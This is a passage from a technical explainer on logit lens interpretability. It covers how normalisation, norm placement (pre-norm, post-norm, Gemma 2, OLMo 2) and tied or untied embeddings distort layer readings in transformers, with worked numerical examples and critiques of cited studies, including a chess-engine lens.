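Their remedy, the Normalized Logit Lens, rescales each vector before the lens applies its normalisation. Scaling to length 1 would be enough in GPT-2 medium, whose vectors have 1,024 coordinates, because the variance would then be about 0.001, a hundred times $\epsilon$. With this change, more of the cells in the Messi example showed words related to "Paris" and fewer showed "VIDIA". In a second example, they trained GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2, to say that Pikachu is a type of "music", and the new answer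 appeared in many cells that had previously held unreadable characters. Rescaling can't change a vector that is exactly zero, and the last layer's gradients are zero at every position except the final one.

The drawback is that a legible word no longer shows that the vector has any effect. *Backward Lens* reports that the "VIDIA" vectors have a negligible influence on the weights, and that remains true once they decode to "Paris". Its figures colour each cell by the vector's original length, which is worth copying.

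Ordinary hidden states nearly always have large enough norms that $\epsilon$ doesn't matter, so the extra rescaling changes nothing. The problem is more likely when someone decodes a smaller vector, such as the output of one attention head or the difference between two hidden states.

### Splitting a logit with a frozen scale

A related method, direct logit attribution, measures how much each part of the model contributed to a token's final logit. It can't simply apply the norm and unembedding to the embedding and each attention and MLP output separately, because the norm would rescale every part to the same standard size and the results wouldn't sum to the final logit.

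The usual solution is to freeze the scale. Each component $c$ is divided by the scale of the complete last hidden state, $h_L$, whatever its own size:

$$\text{contribution}_t(c) = \frac{(g \odot c) \cdot w_t}{\sigma(h_L)}$$

This is the form Rana uses for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and with RMSNorm the contributions add up exactly to the logit. LayerNorm also requires accounting for the mean subtraction and the bias term. The previous section's logit figures for the last layer's MLP are contributions of this kind. In the same layer, attention lowered the forbidden word's logit by 0.8 when the model broke the rule and by 1.2 when it obeyed. However, each prompt has its own $\sigma(h_L)$, so the averages alone can't show whether a difference between two groups of prompts comes from what the component wrote or from the norm of the final hidden state.

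*Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) explains that the logit lens reads partial sums of the residual stream, while attribution reads the individual terms. Because the lens renormalises the sum at each layer, subtracting one layer's lens logits from the next layer's doesn't give the later layer's contribution.

Adding a third coordinate to the worked example shows the difference. The hidden state is now $(3, 4, 0)$, the gains for the first two coordinates are unchanged, and both tokens have zero weight on the third. The vector's length is 5, its root mean square is 2.89, and the lens gives A a probability of 0.80. The next layer adds $(0, 0, 12)$, which raises the length to 13 and the root mean square to 7.51. The probability of A falls to 0.63, even though the layer's attributed contribution to both tokens is zero.

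Both results are correct, because the layer wrote nothing about A or B but still made the lens reading less confident. An analyst who saw only the lens might search that layer for evidence against A, which isn't there. Seeing only the attributions might lead them to conclude that the layer had no effect.

The less the scale would change without the component, the better the frozen scale is as an approximation. Some descriptions don't make this approximation clear. *CoRect* (2026), for instance, splits logits among layers by treating the norm as locally linear "or absorbing it into the projection". The projection can absorb the gain exactly, but absorbing the scale is only approximate because it differs for every hidden state.

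Chlenski and colleagues separate the two effects of a change in the hidden state from $h$ to $h'$. Writing $f(h)$ for the scale and $\Delta h$ for $h - h'$, the change in the normalised vector (before the gain) is

$$\frac{\Delta h}{f(h)} + h' \, \frac{f(h') - f(h)}{f(h)\,f(h')}$$

The first term is the direct effect, which a frozen scale keeps. The second is the indirect effect of the change in scale, which a frozen scale drops. The indirect effect can be nonzero even if $\Delta h$ has no component in the direction that separates the two answers. In one experiment, sentences were deleted one at a time from prompts that ask a yes-or-no question about a passage, and the responses of different models were compared. The indirect effects were small for the pair of models plotted. This is some reassurance about freezing the scale for changes of that kind, when the measure is the balance between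 two answers. It is little evidence about single neurons, where there is a clear counterexample.

### Neurons that act through the scale

Some neurons in the last layer of GPT-2 small have large output weights but hardly any direct effect on the logits. This puzzled researchers because weight decay should have shrunk those weights unless they did something useful. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu et al., NeurIPS 2024) showed that these "entropy neurons" act mainly through the final norm.

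They looked for directions in the hidden state that have almost no effect on any logit after multiplication by $W_U$. GPT-2 small's hidden states have 768 coordinates, and about a dozen independent directions fit this description. The entropy neurons write almost exclusively into those directions. As with the third coordinate in the example above, this makes the hidden state longer, so the norm divides by a larger scale and all the logits shrink.

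To measure this, Stolfo and colleagues replaced a neuron's activation with its average and recorded how much the model's loss changed over 25,600 tokens of web text. They then repeated this with the norm's denominator held at its original value. The two results differed substantially for the six entropy neurons, but not significantly for 100 randomly chosen neurons. In some cases, the effect of an entropy neuron with the denominator fixed was only a small fraction of its total effect. Direct logit attribution also fixes the denominator, so it would have missed most of what these neurons do.

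The neurons substantially change the output's entropy but barely change the order of the tokens. Similar neurons exist in larger GPT-2 and Pythia models, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B, so they don't require LayerNorm or a small model. On repeated text, for example, the neurons raise the output's entropy when the model could easily become overconfident that the repetition will continue.

A logit lens reading taken just before the last MLP lacks the length those neurons add to the hidden state. If they are active on that text, the reading may have lower entropy than the final output even though the candidate tokens are in the same order. A rise in entropy at the last layer is therefore poor evidence that the layer has added information against the answer. It is better to compare the ranks first, because if they haven't changed, a change in scale is a likely explanation.

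### GPT-2 without LayerNorm

Removing the norm is another way to find out what it contributes. *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning* (2024) gradually removed the LayerNorm layers from GPT-2 small while training continued on 500 million tokens. The resulting model's loss was within 0.05 of the original's, and its accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion, fell by half a percentage point. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni and Schaeffer, 2025) extended the procedure to every size of GPT-2, and the largest model's loss rose by 0.03.

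In these models no scale depends on the input, so direct logit attribution gives each component's exact direct effect without freezing a scale. The lens's logits at a given layer are the sum of all contributions up to that layer, and the difference between the logits at consecutive layers is the later layer's contribution. Applying the lens without a norm is therefore correct for these models, although it is a mistake for the original GPT-2.

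Baroni and Schaeffer also found that GPT-2's confidence neurons are inactive in the models without LayerNorm. This independently supports Stolfo and colleagues' account that those neurons work by changing the scale.

A third result comes from attribution patching, which uses the model's gradients to estimate the effect of replacing an activation. This takes much less compute than rerunning the model for every replacement, but the estimates can be badly off. Removing LayerNorm didn't significantly improve their accuracy, so most of the error presumably comes from other nonlinear parts of the network, such as the attention patterns and the MLPs.

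Besides removing normalisation from GPT-2, fine-tuning changed the weights, and at least the confidence neurons no longer function as they did. An exact attribution in a fine-tuned model therefore doesn't measure the error of the frozen-scale attribution in the original.

### Which readings compare across layers

A quantity is comparable across layers, in the sense that matters here, if two hidden states that point in the same direction get the same value whichever layers they come from. For a model with RMSNorm, the recipes differ as follows:

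| Recipe | Rank | Probability and entropy | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No norm | comparable | change with the length of the hidden state | may have the wrong top token |
| Norm without gain | comparable | comparable | may have the wrong top token |
| Each layer's own norm, gains not folded | changes with the layer's gain | change with the layer's gain | may have the wrong top token |
| Final norm once | comparable | comparable | matches the model |
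| Final gain, scale frozen at the last layer's value | comparable | change with the length of the hidden state | matches the model |

Despite its entry for entropy, the frozen scale is useful for measuring how much of the final logit has built up by a given layer, in units that can be added together. The hidden state's length is a legitimate part of that measurement. A short early hidden state will give a flat token distribution under a frozen scale, but may give a peaked one under the ordinary final norm, which stretches it to full size.

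The entries for rank need more care with LayerNorm, because omitting the norm also omits the mean subtraction and the bias, both of which can reorder tokens. If the scale is frozen and the bias is included, even the ranks depend on the hidden state's length, because the bias dominates when the hidden state is short and matters less as it grows.

Applying the final norm once is therefore the sensible default, because it is the only recipe in the table that treats all layers alike and ends at the model's real output without using a number from the last layer. The entropy it gives at layer 10 still isn't the model's uncertainty at layer 10. The norm discards the length of the hidden state, and a few outlier dimensions can dominate the scale and flatten the predicted distribution at some layers more than others. In models without a bias, ranks don't depend on the scale, so a claim about when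 an answer reaches the top rank is safer than a claim about how confident the model was at that layer. If the claim also holds when the final norm's gain is left out, the gain didn't produce the result.

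## Reading models that place their normalisation layers elsewhere

The usual formula for the lens, which deletes the later layers and applies the final norm once, was derived for pre-norm models. In a footnote, Belrose and colleagues restrict it to those models because pre-norm layers are "more unambiguously iterative". The formula also holds for most other norm placements, but not for post-norm.

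### Four update rules

In the rules below, $x$ is the state that enters a sublayer (attention or MLP), $M$ is what the sublayer computes, and $y$ is the state that leaves it.

| Design | Update rule | Example | Is the residual stream a plain sum? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-norm | $y = x + M(\text{Norm}(x))$ | Llama 3 | yes |
| Post-norm | $y = \text{Norm}(x + M(x))$ | BERT | no |
| Norms on both sides | $y = x + \text{Norm}(M(\text{Norm}(x)))$ | Gemma 2 | yes |
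| Norm on the output | $y = x + \text{Norm}(M(x))$ | OLMo 2 | yes |

Google's report *Gemma 2* (2024) confirms that the model applies RMSNorm to both the input and the output of every attention and feedforward sublayer. Its overview table lists "Post-norm" as "yes", but this norm acts on the sublayer's output before it is added to the residual stream, so Gemma 2 is not a post-norm model in the sense used here. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) also describes norms on both sides of each sublayer, plus one final RMSNorm before the output matrix.

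*2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025) says that OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, normalises the outputs of its sublayers "instead of the inputs". The paper's main equation gives the MLP the state from before attention, but a later table gives it the state from after attention. The table is presumably right, because it compares the rule with the previous OLMo's, which applies attention and the MLP in the same order. The residual stream is a sum either way, but anyone who rebuilds a layer from the equation would get the wrong hidden states.

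*Peri-LN* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) groups OLMo 2 with Gemma 2 as models that put norms around each sublayer. The OLMo 2 developers' report is the better authority on whether the model also normalises each sublayer's inputs.

If the stream is a plain sum, setting the later terms to zero leaves $h_\ell$ unchanged, and the usual lens is correct. With LayerNorm on the output, the result would depend on whether the zero went in before or after the norm, because LayerNorm turns a zero vector into its learned bias. Gemma 2 and OLMo 2 both use RMSNorm, which keeps a zero vector at zero, so the order doesn't matter. The poor readings *JLence* found in the middle of Gemma-2-9b therefore can't come from norms that the lens skipped.

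The output norm does matter when someone splits a logit into contributions. A hook on the attention module would usually capture the vector before that norm, but the model adds the vector after it to the stream. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026), which studies refusals in OLMo and Llama models, shows how large the error can be. Splitting an OLMo model's attention output into heads without the norm gave a total of 3.05, where 1 would be exact. Dividing each head's output by the root mean square of the whole sublayer output, then multiplying by the norm's gain, brought the total to 0.9999. Llama 3.1, which is pre-norm, needed no correction and gave 1.0008.

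### Why the usual lens fails on post-norm models

Number the sublayers of a post-norm model from 1 to $K$, and let $h_k$ be the state after sublayer $k$ and its norm:

$$h_k = \text{Norm}_k\big(h_{k-1} + M_k(h_{k-1})\big)$$

To read $h_\ell$, the lens sets every later $M_k$ to zero. In a pre-norm model, nothing would then happen to $h_\ell$ until the final norm. Here each norm sits outside the addition, so it still acts when the sublayer adds nothing:

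$$h_K = \text{Norm}_K\big(\text{Norm}_{K-1}(\dots \text{Norm}_{\ell+1}(h_\ell))\big)$$

RMSNorm makes this chain easy to simplify because, as *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) notes, it has no mean subtraction or learned bias. Each norm cancels whatever overall factor the previous one introduced. Ignoring the tiny constant $\epsilon$, what remains is

$$h_K = \frac{g_{\ell+1} \odot \dots \odot g_K \odot h_\ell}{\text{rms}(g_{\ell+1} \odot \dots \odot g_{K-1} \odot h_\ell)}$$

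The correct reading therefore multiplies the state by the product of all the later gains. The usual lens applies only the last norm, so it multiplies by $g_K$ alone. If the output matrix has no bias, the denominator only changes how peaked the distribution is, but the missing gains can change which token ranks first.

Small differences between gains can compound. In a model with 15 layers and two norms per layer, the state after layer 5 still has 20 norms ahead of it. If one coordinate had a gain of 1.1 in all of them and another had 0.9, the product would favour the first coordinate by a factor of 55. Trained gains are probably less consistent than this, and some of them will cancel, but a reader can't tell from the grid how much.

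With LayerNorm, the code has to run the norms in order instead of multiplying their gains together in advance. Each norm subtracts a new mean and adds a bias that later norms rescale.

Skipping the norms can still give a legible reading. BERT is a post-norm model, and Kao and colleagues could use its output layer to reconstruct the input from every hidden layer. But a legible reading from a post-norm model may not match the output the model would give if its later sublayers added nothing.

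### A two-layer example

Suppose a post-norm model uses RMSNorm and, for simplicity, has one sublayer per layer. As in the earlier examples, token A's logit is the first coordinate of the final vector and token B's is the second. We want to read the state $h = (3, 4)$, which is followed by two more layers with gains of $(2, 0.5)$ and $(0.8, 1.5)$.

| Step | Correct reading | Usual lens |
|---|---|---|
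| State | (3, 4) | (3, 4) |
| After the first later norm | (1.70, 0.57) | skipped |
| After the second later norm | (1.07, 0.67) | (0.68, 1.70) |
| Top token | A, 0.60 | B, 0.73 |

The product of the gains, $(1.6, 0.75)$, gives the same answer in one step. It turns $h$ into $(4.8, 3)$, and dividing by 4.47, the root mean square of $(6, 2)$, gives $(1.07, 0.67)$. The usual lens picks the wrong token and assigns it a higher probability than the correct reading assigns to the right one.

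### A post-norm lens for a chess network

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, built a lens of this kind for Leela Chess Zero, an open chess engine. Its network is a post-norm transformer with 15 layers that treats each of the 64 squares of the board as a token. Each sublayer follows the rule

$$y = \text{LayerNorm}(\alpha x + M(x))$$

where $\alpha$ is a constant of about 2.34 that stabilises training.

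To read a layer, they run the network with the output of every later attention and MLP sublayer set to zero. They keep the later norms and their gains, but recompute each mean and standard deviation from the altered state instead of reusing the values from the normal run. They keep $\alpha$ too, although the norms cancel it here.

They set the biases of the later norms to zero because these biases are constants that later layers add, and the lens is supposed to remove what later layers add. They reach this view by writing the network's final state as the sum of the input, the attention outputs, the MLP outputs and the biases, minus the means that the norms subtract. In that sum, a norm's bias plays the same part as the biases inside the attention and MLP sublayers. The gains, however, multiply everything that earlier layers added, so removing them would change the part of the state the lens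 is meant to read.

The argument is reasonable but not conclusive. Sandmann and colleagues acknowledge that the biases may also help translate between the coordinates of different layers, so removing them could make a reading worse. The ordinary lens includes the final norm's bias at every layer, whereas the Leela lens leaves out the last layer's norm biases in every reading except the last, where the network's real output contains them. Some of the change between the last two readings could therefore come from the biases alone. The effect seems small in practice, since keeping the biases changed the share of chess puzzles solved by at most 2.7 percentage points at any layer.

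The readout also differs from a language model's, which predicts the next token from one position. A chess move involves two squares, so Leela's policy head, the part that chooses moves, computes two vectors for each square, one representing it as a starting point and the other as a destination. The dot product of a starting vector and a destination vector gives the logit of that move (promotions need an extra step). The lens therefore has to pass the states of all 64 squares through the policy head together. Softmax then turns the logits of the legal moves into probabilities.

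Sandmann and colleagues used the resulting readings to run a chess tournament between the layers, with each layer playing its top-ranked move. They then calculated Elo ratings, the standard measure of chess strength. The input alone scored 351, the first layer 609 and the twelfth layer 1,117, and the last three layers raised this to 2,268. This rise is only weak evidence that the lens is right, because a lens that skipped norms would also tend to improve with depth, as later layers have fewer norms left to skip.

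More surprisingly, in some puzzles with one clearly winning move, an intermediate layer ranks that move first but the final output does not. The paper calls these forgotten puzzles. Sacrifices appear in 57% of them, compared with 26% of solved puzzles. In a larger set of 8,648 forgotten puzzles, the right move still ranked first after the last attention sublayer in 63.4% of cases, which suggests that the top-ranked move changes in the last MLP.

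The discrepancy at the last step seems to come at least partly from the model rather than the lens. In an ordinary run without the lens, the MLP's output is far larger in the last layer than in the layers before, so the last layer could overturn an earlier choice.

The other observation comes from an experiment in which Sandmann and colleagues changed the states after the second-to-last layer so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats, then let the last layer run normally. In their general collection of 10,000 puzzles, this recovered 62.4% of the forgotten ones. The same edit also solved 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved before, so recovering a puzzle doesn't prove that an earlier layer had found the answer. But the gap is large, which fits the claim that the network was closer to producing the forgotten answers than the answers no layer had found.

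### Norm placement changes which layers do the work

Leela's strength rises most steeply in its last layers. Norm placement might be one cause, but there is no pre-norm version of Leela to compare it with. For language models, Li, Yin and Liu (2024) made this comparison in *Mix-LN*. They trained two LLaMA models with 130 million parameters on the same web text, identical except that one was pre-norm and the other post-norm. The pre-norm model reached a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 26.78, almost the same as the post-norm model's 26.95.

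They compared the layers in two ways that don't use a lens. They measured the angle between the states entering different layers, where a small angle means that the layers in between changed the state little. They also measured how much accuracy the model lost on a set of easy science questions when they removed a single layer.

In the post-norm model, the first three layers changed the state least. Removing any one of layers 0 to 7 reduced accuracy only slightly, while layers 9 to 11 were critical. In the pre-norm model, by contrast, the deep layers were very similar to one another, and removing almost any layer after the first made hardly any difference. A correct lens should therefore show the post-norm model's answer forming later than the pre-norm model's, although Li and colleagues didn't run one.

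The angles agree with the removal results but are weaker evidence, because in a post-norm model the gains turn the state even if the sublayer adds nothing. In the two-layer example, the first of the later norms turns $(3, 4)$ by about 35 degrees. Some of the angle between two post-norm layers may therefore come from the norm rather than from new computation.

The comparison is limited to small models. At 250 million parameters and above, the post-norm models failed to train properly, with perplexities around 1,400. Li and colleagues found a similar contrast between two larger public models, Llama 2 7B (pre-norm) and BERT-large (post-norm), but these models also differ in their training data, activation functions and context length.

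Norms on both sides of a sublayer seem to change the division of labour too. Kim and colleagues trained models of up to 3.2 billion parameters with each of three designs. In their pre-norm models, the variance of the hidden state grew exponentially with depth, so each new sublayer output was a smaller share of the whole. A norm on the output limits this growth. If every normalised output has a variance of about $\beta_0$, then each addition raises the variance of the state by roughly that amount:

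$$\text{Var}(x_{\ell+1}) \approx \text{Var}(x_\ell) + \beta_0$$

In Kim and colleagues' experiments, the hidden states of neighbouring layers were more alike in the trained pre-norm model than in the trained model with norms on both sides. The comparison is fair because the two models had similar losses (3.43 and 3.34 at 400 million parameters). It gives a reason to expect logit lens readings to keep changing up to a later layer in a model like Gemma 2, which has norms on both sides, than in a pre-norm model like Llama. The post-norm models had much higher losses (7.46 at the same size), so they are a poor guide to how a well-trained post-norm model behaves.

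### Telling a real difference from a lens error

If the lens's top prediction stops changing at layer 6 of 12 in a pre-norm model and at layer 10 in a post-norm model, the gap could be a real difference of the kind Li and colleagues found, or it could be the result of skipped norms.

The last-layer test can't distinguish the two, because a post-norm model has no later norms to skip at its last layer, so even the wrong lens can pass. A better test is to run the model once for each layer, with everything the later sublayers add set to zero, and compare all the resulting logits with the lens's. They should agree at every layer, apart from rounding. If the norms have biases, the run and the lens must treat them the same way, and the comparison between the models is worth repeating with and without the biases.

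Once both lenses pass the zeroing test, the next step is to compare the models without decoding their states. The most direct way is to remove one layer at a time and measure how much performance drops. Measuring the size of each sublayer's output relative to the state it is added to takes less compute. If the post-norm model's performance drops little without an early layer and a lot without a late one, and the pre-norm model doesn't show this pattern, the gap between the two lens curves is probably real. If both models respond to removal in much the same way, the lens is the more likely source of the gap. Even a correctly built lens can fail to decode a prediction until the late layers because earlier layers use different coordinates, and the zeroing test doesn't detect this.

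Even a real difference between two models may not come from their norms. Li and colleagues could attribute the difference they found to norm placement because their two models were otherwise the same. Models released by different developers almost always differ in other ways too.

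## Telling a prediction from the input token: tied and untied embeddings

A model with tied embeddings uses one matrix both to turn input tokens into vectors and to score output tokens, while an untied model uses a separate matrix for each. GPT-2 and OPT are tied, according to *Reading Without a Reader* (2026). Among newer models, *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) lists Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and SmolLM2 as tied, and DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3-32B and OLMo 2 as untied. In a tied model, a token can rank first in an early logit lens reading simply because it is the input token.

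### Dot products at the embedding layer

Let $e_s$ be the input vector of the current token $s$, and $w_t$ the output vector of any token $t$. Without the norm, the lens reads the embedding layer by computing $e_s \cdot w_t$ for every $t$. In a tied model $w_t = e_t$, so the logit is

$$z_t = e_s \cdot e_t = \|e_s\|\,\|e_t\| \cos\theta_{st}$$

where $\theta_{st}$ is the angle between the two vectors. The input token's own logit is $\|e_s\|^2$, because its angle with itself is zero. Another token $t$ outranks it exactly when

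$$\|e_t\| \cos\theta_{st} > \|e_s\|$$

If all the embeddings had the same length, the input token would always come first, since a cosine is at most 1. *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) describes a tied output layer as choosing the token whose embedding has the highest cosine similarity to the hidden state. That description is correct only if the embeddings have the same length, because the output layer compares dot products.

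Four vocabularies of two tokens show what can happen:

| Vocabulary | Vectors | Logits of A and B when the input is A | Logits of A and B when the input is B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied, equal lengths | A (1, 0), B (0, 1) | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1 |
| Tied, unequal lengths | A (1, 0), B (2, 2) | 1 and 2 | 2 and 8 |
| Tied, crowded | A (10, 1), B (11, 0) | 101 and 110 | 110 and 121 |
| Untied | inputs A (1, 0), B (0, 1); outputs A (0, 1), B (1, 0) | 0 and 1 | 1 and 0 |

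When the two vectors have equal lengths, each token returns itself. When their lengths differ, the longer vector, B, scores highest whichever token the model reads. B also always scores highest in the crowded vocabulary, although it is only 9% longer than A, because the two vectors point in almost the same direction. In the untied vocabulary, each token returns the other.

With the final norm applied, the input token's logit is still a weighted sum of squares, apart from the scale and any bias, as long as the gains are positive. LayerNorm's mean subtraction alters that sum slightly. GPT-2 also adds a position vector to each embedding before the first layer, so a reading taken there reflects the position vector as well as the token's vector.

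*Copy Suppression* (2023), a study of one attention head in GPT-2 small, notes that function words such as "of" and "the" tend to have shorter vectors than the average token. Their dot products with themselves are therefore small, which makes them the words least likely to return themselves.

The most striking figures on crowding come from online forum comments, not a published study. One commenter reported an average cosine similarity between embeddings of 0.960 in GPT-Neo 125M, an open model built to resemble GPT-3, and 0.225 in GPT-2 small. At a cosine of 0.960, another token's embedding has to be only about 4% longer than the input token's to outrank it. At 0.225, it has to be about 4.4 times as long. These are averages, and a token's closest competitor will be more similar than that. The commenter also reported that multiplying GPT-2's embeddings by its output matrix almost always gives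 back the input token, while doing the same in GPT-Neo always gives the token with the longest vector.

In a follow-up in the same discussion, a commenter measured GPT-Neo's average similarity at 0.93 and traced it to a large constant vector that all its embeddings share. The embeddings have an average length of 11.4, and their mean has a length of 11. The square of 11/11.4 is 0.93, so the shared vector accounts for nearly all the similarity. After the commenter subtracted it, the average similarity fell to 0.0024.

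A tied model can carry a shared vector $c$ without any direct effect on its output. If $e_t = c + d_t$, then a final hidden state $h$ gives token $t$ the logit

$$h \cdot e_t = h \cdot c + h \cdot d_t$$

and softmax cancels $h \cdot c$ because it is the same for every token. When the lens reads an embedding, however, $c$ is also part of the vector being read. This adds $c \cdot d_t$ to the logit of token $t$ whatever the input was, which amounts to a fixed preference for some tokens.

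Crowding is common in tied models but not universal. *Representational Capacity* (Guha, 2026) compared the embeddings of dozens of open models and found two groups. In the first, nearly all the models are tied, and the average similarity is typically between 0.1 and 0.9. In the second, similarities cluster tightly around zero. A few tied models belong to the second group and some untied ones to the first, so you can't predict what a model's embedding layer will show just from knowing that the model is tied.

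### What an untied model shows instead

In an untied model, a token's output vector need not resemble its input vector. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (Lopardo, Harish and colleagues, 2026) reports an average cosine similarity between the two of 0.012 in an untied OLMo model with a billion parameters and −0.001 in Pythia 2.8B. A lens reading at the embedding layer of these models therefore has no built-in bias towards the input token.

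In an untied model, a reading taken before any layers have run could even show a sensible guess at the next token, because training can make the product of the input embedding and the output vector, $e_s \cdot w_t$, large whenever $t$ often follows $s$. A tied model can't do this properly because it uses one matrix for both, and $e_s \cdot e_t$ equals $e_t \cdot e_s$. If "Angeles" scored highly after "Los", then "Los" would score equally highly after "Angeles". *Copy Suppression* cites an earlier proof that a tied model without any layers can't perfectly capture which words follow which. A tied model needs its layers to turn the current token into a prediction, and a reading taken before they have run mostly shows the current token.

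Comparing the two matrices in an interpretability library does not reliably show whether a model is tied. *Towards Interpreting Language Models* (2024) points out that TransformerLens centres the output matrix and folds the final norm into it, but does neither to the embedding matrix. The two therefore differ even in GPT-2, which is tied. The model's configuration file or original weights show whether it is tied.

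### Input tokens in later layers

Each layer only adds to the residual stream, so the embedding remains part of the sum after the first layer. In a tied model, it therefore contributes $\|e_s\|^2$ to the input token's logit, before the division by the scale. This can keep the input token as the top prediction until some layer adds a vector that cancels the embedding or another token's logit becomes larger.

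Belrose and colleagues found that in BLOOM and OPT-125M, the lens's top token is often the input token in more than half the layers. In BLOOM 560M, the lens gives that token a very high probability at many layers and positions. They illustrate this with a sample grid for each model, which shows that the problem exists but not how often it occurs in ordinary text. A reader who took these grids as predictions would conclude that the models predict a repeat of nearly every word and switch to other predictions only near the final layer.

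In GPT-2, by contrast, the input token mostly leaves the top of the list after the first layer, and *Copy Suppression* suggests why. In GPT-2 small, the first layer's MLP writes its own representation of the current token, and later layers often rely on that instead of the original embedding. *Copy Suppression* reports that deleting the embedding from the residual stream just after this MLP slightly lowered the average loss over 3,000 web documents, from 3.047 to 3.044.

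The same paper suggests that some attention heads in tied models may exist partly to remove the input token. These "negative heads" lower the score of tokens that already appear in the text. The strongest ones the paper found were in GPT-2 small and Stanford's GPT models, which are all tied. But negative heads also occur in untied models, so cancelling the embedding can't be their only purpose. If they do cancel it in tied models, a lens reading taken before such a head would show a token the model is about to remove.

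How long the input token survives also depends on the text. In *interpreting GPT*, nostalgebraist gave GPT-2 a passage that used the phrase "when people say plasma" twice. At the first "plasma", the token kept a strikingly high rank through the layers. At the position just before the second one, where "plasma" was the correct next word, it rose to the top only in the last layers. He guessed that early layers preserve rare tokens so that later positions can copy them, but he noted that "G" and "PT" were poorly preserved in another passage, where they should have been just as surprising. Even commas within a single passage were preserved to different degrees. One prompt is therefore weak evidence of how long a model retains its input.

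### Whether tying makes the lens work

People often attribute the lens's success on GPT-2 to the model's tied embeddings, meaning that it uses the same matrix to embed tokens and to produce logits. The first vectors represent input tokens and the last represent predictions in the same space, so it seems natural that this matrix could also decode the vectors in between.

GPT-Neo shows that tied embeddings are not sufficient for the lens to give readable words in the middle layers. *Towards Interpreting Language Models* describes its 125M, 1.3B and 2.7B versions as tied, like GPT-2. Yet Belrose and colleagues could find no interpretable predictions before layer 21 of the 32-layer GPT-Neo 2.7B, even with an extended lens that also runs the model's last layer. Tying isn't necessary either, because the lens gives readable words in the middle layers of untied models such as Llama-3.1-8B, where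 "steward" appeared in response to the pilot analogy.

This makes sense because tying constrains only the input and output embeddings, so the layers in between can use other coordinates. The reasons nostalgebraist gave for the lens working, residual connections and weight decay, apply to both tied and untied models.

The shared vector in GPT-Neo's embeddings may explain part of the failure, at least near the input, but no one in the forum discussion tested this. Drifting coordinates and a few extreme dimensions are other possible causes.

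### What training does to a shared matrix

If one matrix has two jobs, training may favour one of them. Lopardo and colleagues tested this by asking whether the matrix of a tied model looks more like the input matrix or the output matrix of a similar untied model. They used three pairs:

| Tied model | Untied model | Main difference besides tying |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | OLMo-1B-0724 | versions of the training data |
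| GPT-Neo 2.7B | Pythia 2.8B | model design |
| Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | size, and possibly training data |

Separately trained models have unrelated coordinates, so comparing their vectors directly gives similarities close to zero. Lopardo and colleagues therefore fitted a linear map from one matrix to the other and averaged the cosine similarity over tokens. For OLMo, the tied matrix had a similarity of 0.719 with the untied output matrix and 0.525 with the untied input matrix. Restricting the map to rotations widened the gap, to 0.669 against 0.420. The untied model's own input and output matrices had a similarity of 0.574 after a linear map, so the tied matrix was no closer to the untied input matrix than the untied output matrix was.

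For GPT-Neo and Pythia the corresponding figures were 0.637 and 0.507. The Qwen3 models have vectors of different sizes, so the comparison there used each token's ten nearest neighbours. The tied matrix shared 71% of them with the untied output matrix and 37% with the untied input matrix. By the same measure, the gap was much smaller for GPT-Neo, whose tied matrix shared 41% with Pythia's output matrix and 37% with its input matrix. Pythia's two matrices shared 61% with each other, more than either shared with GPT-Neo's. In all three pairs the tied matrix was closer to the untied output matrix than to the input matrix, but other differences between the models evidently affect the similarity too.

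The lengths of the vectors are consistent with this. After 10,000 training steps, the untied OLMo's input vectors all had lengths near their starting values, between about 0.8 and 1.0. In both the untied output matrix and the tied matrix, length rose with a token's frequency, then fell for the most common tokens. These unequal lengths determine whether the lens returns the input token at the embedding layer.

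Lopardo and colleagues also claim that tying makes the early layers less effective. Their evidence comes from the tuned lens, which applies a learned affine map to each layer's hidden state before applying the logit lens. At the input layer, the KL divergence between the tuned lens's prediction and the final output was about 9.2 bits for the tied OLMo and 7.0 for the untied one. It was about 17 bits for GPT-Neo (tied) and 7 for Pythia (untied), and about 25 for the tied Qwen3 model and 12 for the untied one. In the last two pairs, the curves began to converge around layer 10.

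The Qwen3 figure of 25 bits is suspiciously high. Suppose a lens gave every token in a vocabulary of $V$ tokens the same probability. The KL divergence of the final output $p$ from this uniform guess would be

$$\log_2 V - H(p)$$

which is at most $\log_2 V$, or 20 bits even for a vocabulary of a million tokens. The tuned lens could easily make this guess on Qwen3, because a map that outputs zero gives equal logits after RMSNorm. If Lopardo and colleagues measured the divergence in the same direction as Belrose and colleagues, a fully trained map should do better than 25 bits. The 17 bits for GPT-Neo also exceed the 15.6 that a uniform guess over its 50,257 tokens would allow.

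Insufficient training of the maps would explain this. Belrose and colleagues start each map as the identity, so the tuned lens is initially identical to the logit lens. In a tied model, the lens at that point often confidently predicts the input token, which is nearly always wrong and gives a very high KL divergence. Lopardo and colleagues trained the maps for the same number of steps in the tied and untied OLMo models. If they also started from the identity, the tied model's map would have needed more correction in those steps, and part of the gap could come from the method. The OLMo pair is better evidence because its values are below the uniform limit, but training those maps until they stopped improving would show whether undertraining contributes to the gap.

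Lopardo and colleagues acknowledge that they can't be certain the gap reflects meaningful harm to the model, since later layers may compensate. There is some evidence that tying does not do much harm in small models. *onóna* (2026), which proposes a different way of sharing the two matrices, trained an untied model with 142 million parameters as a control, and its final loss was 0.009 nats higher than the tied baseline's.

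The proposed cause is a stronger training signal from the output side. In the untied OLMo, the output matrix changed much faster than the input matrix. After 20,000 steps, the output vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.56 with their starting values, compared with 0.87 for the input vectors. An untied OLMo with 7 billion parameters and Pythia 1B showed the same pattern. Lopardo and colleagues then trained a tied OLMo-1B and recorded the input and output contributions to the shared matrix's gradient separately. Over the first 1,000 steps, about 70% of the total gradient norm came from the output side.

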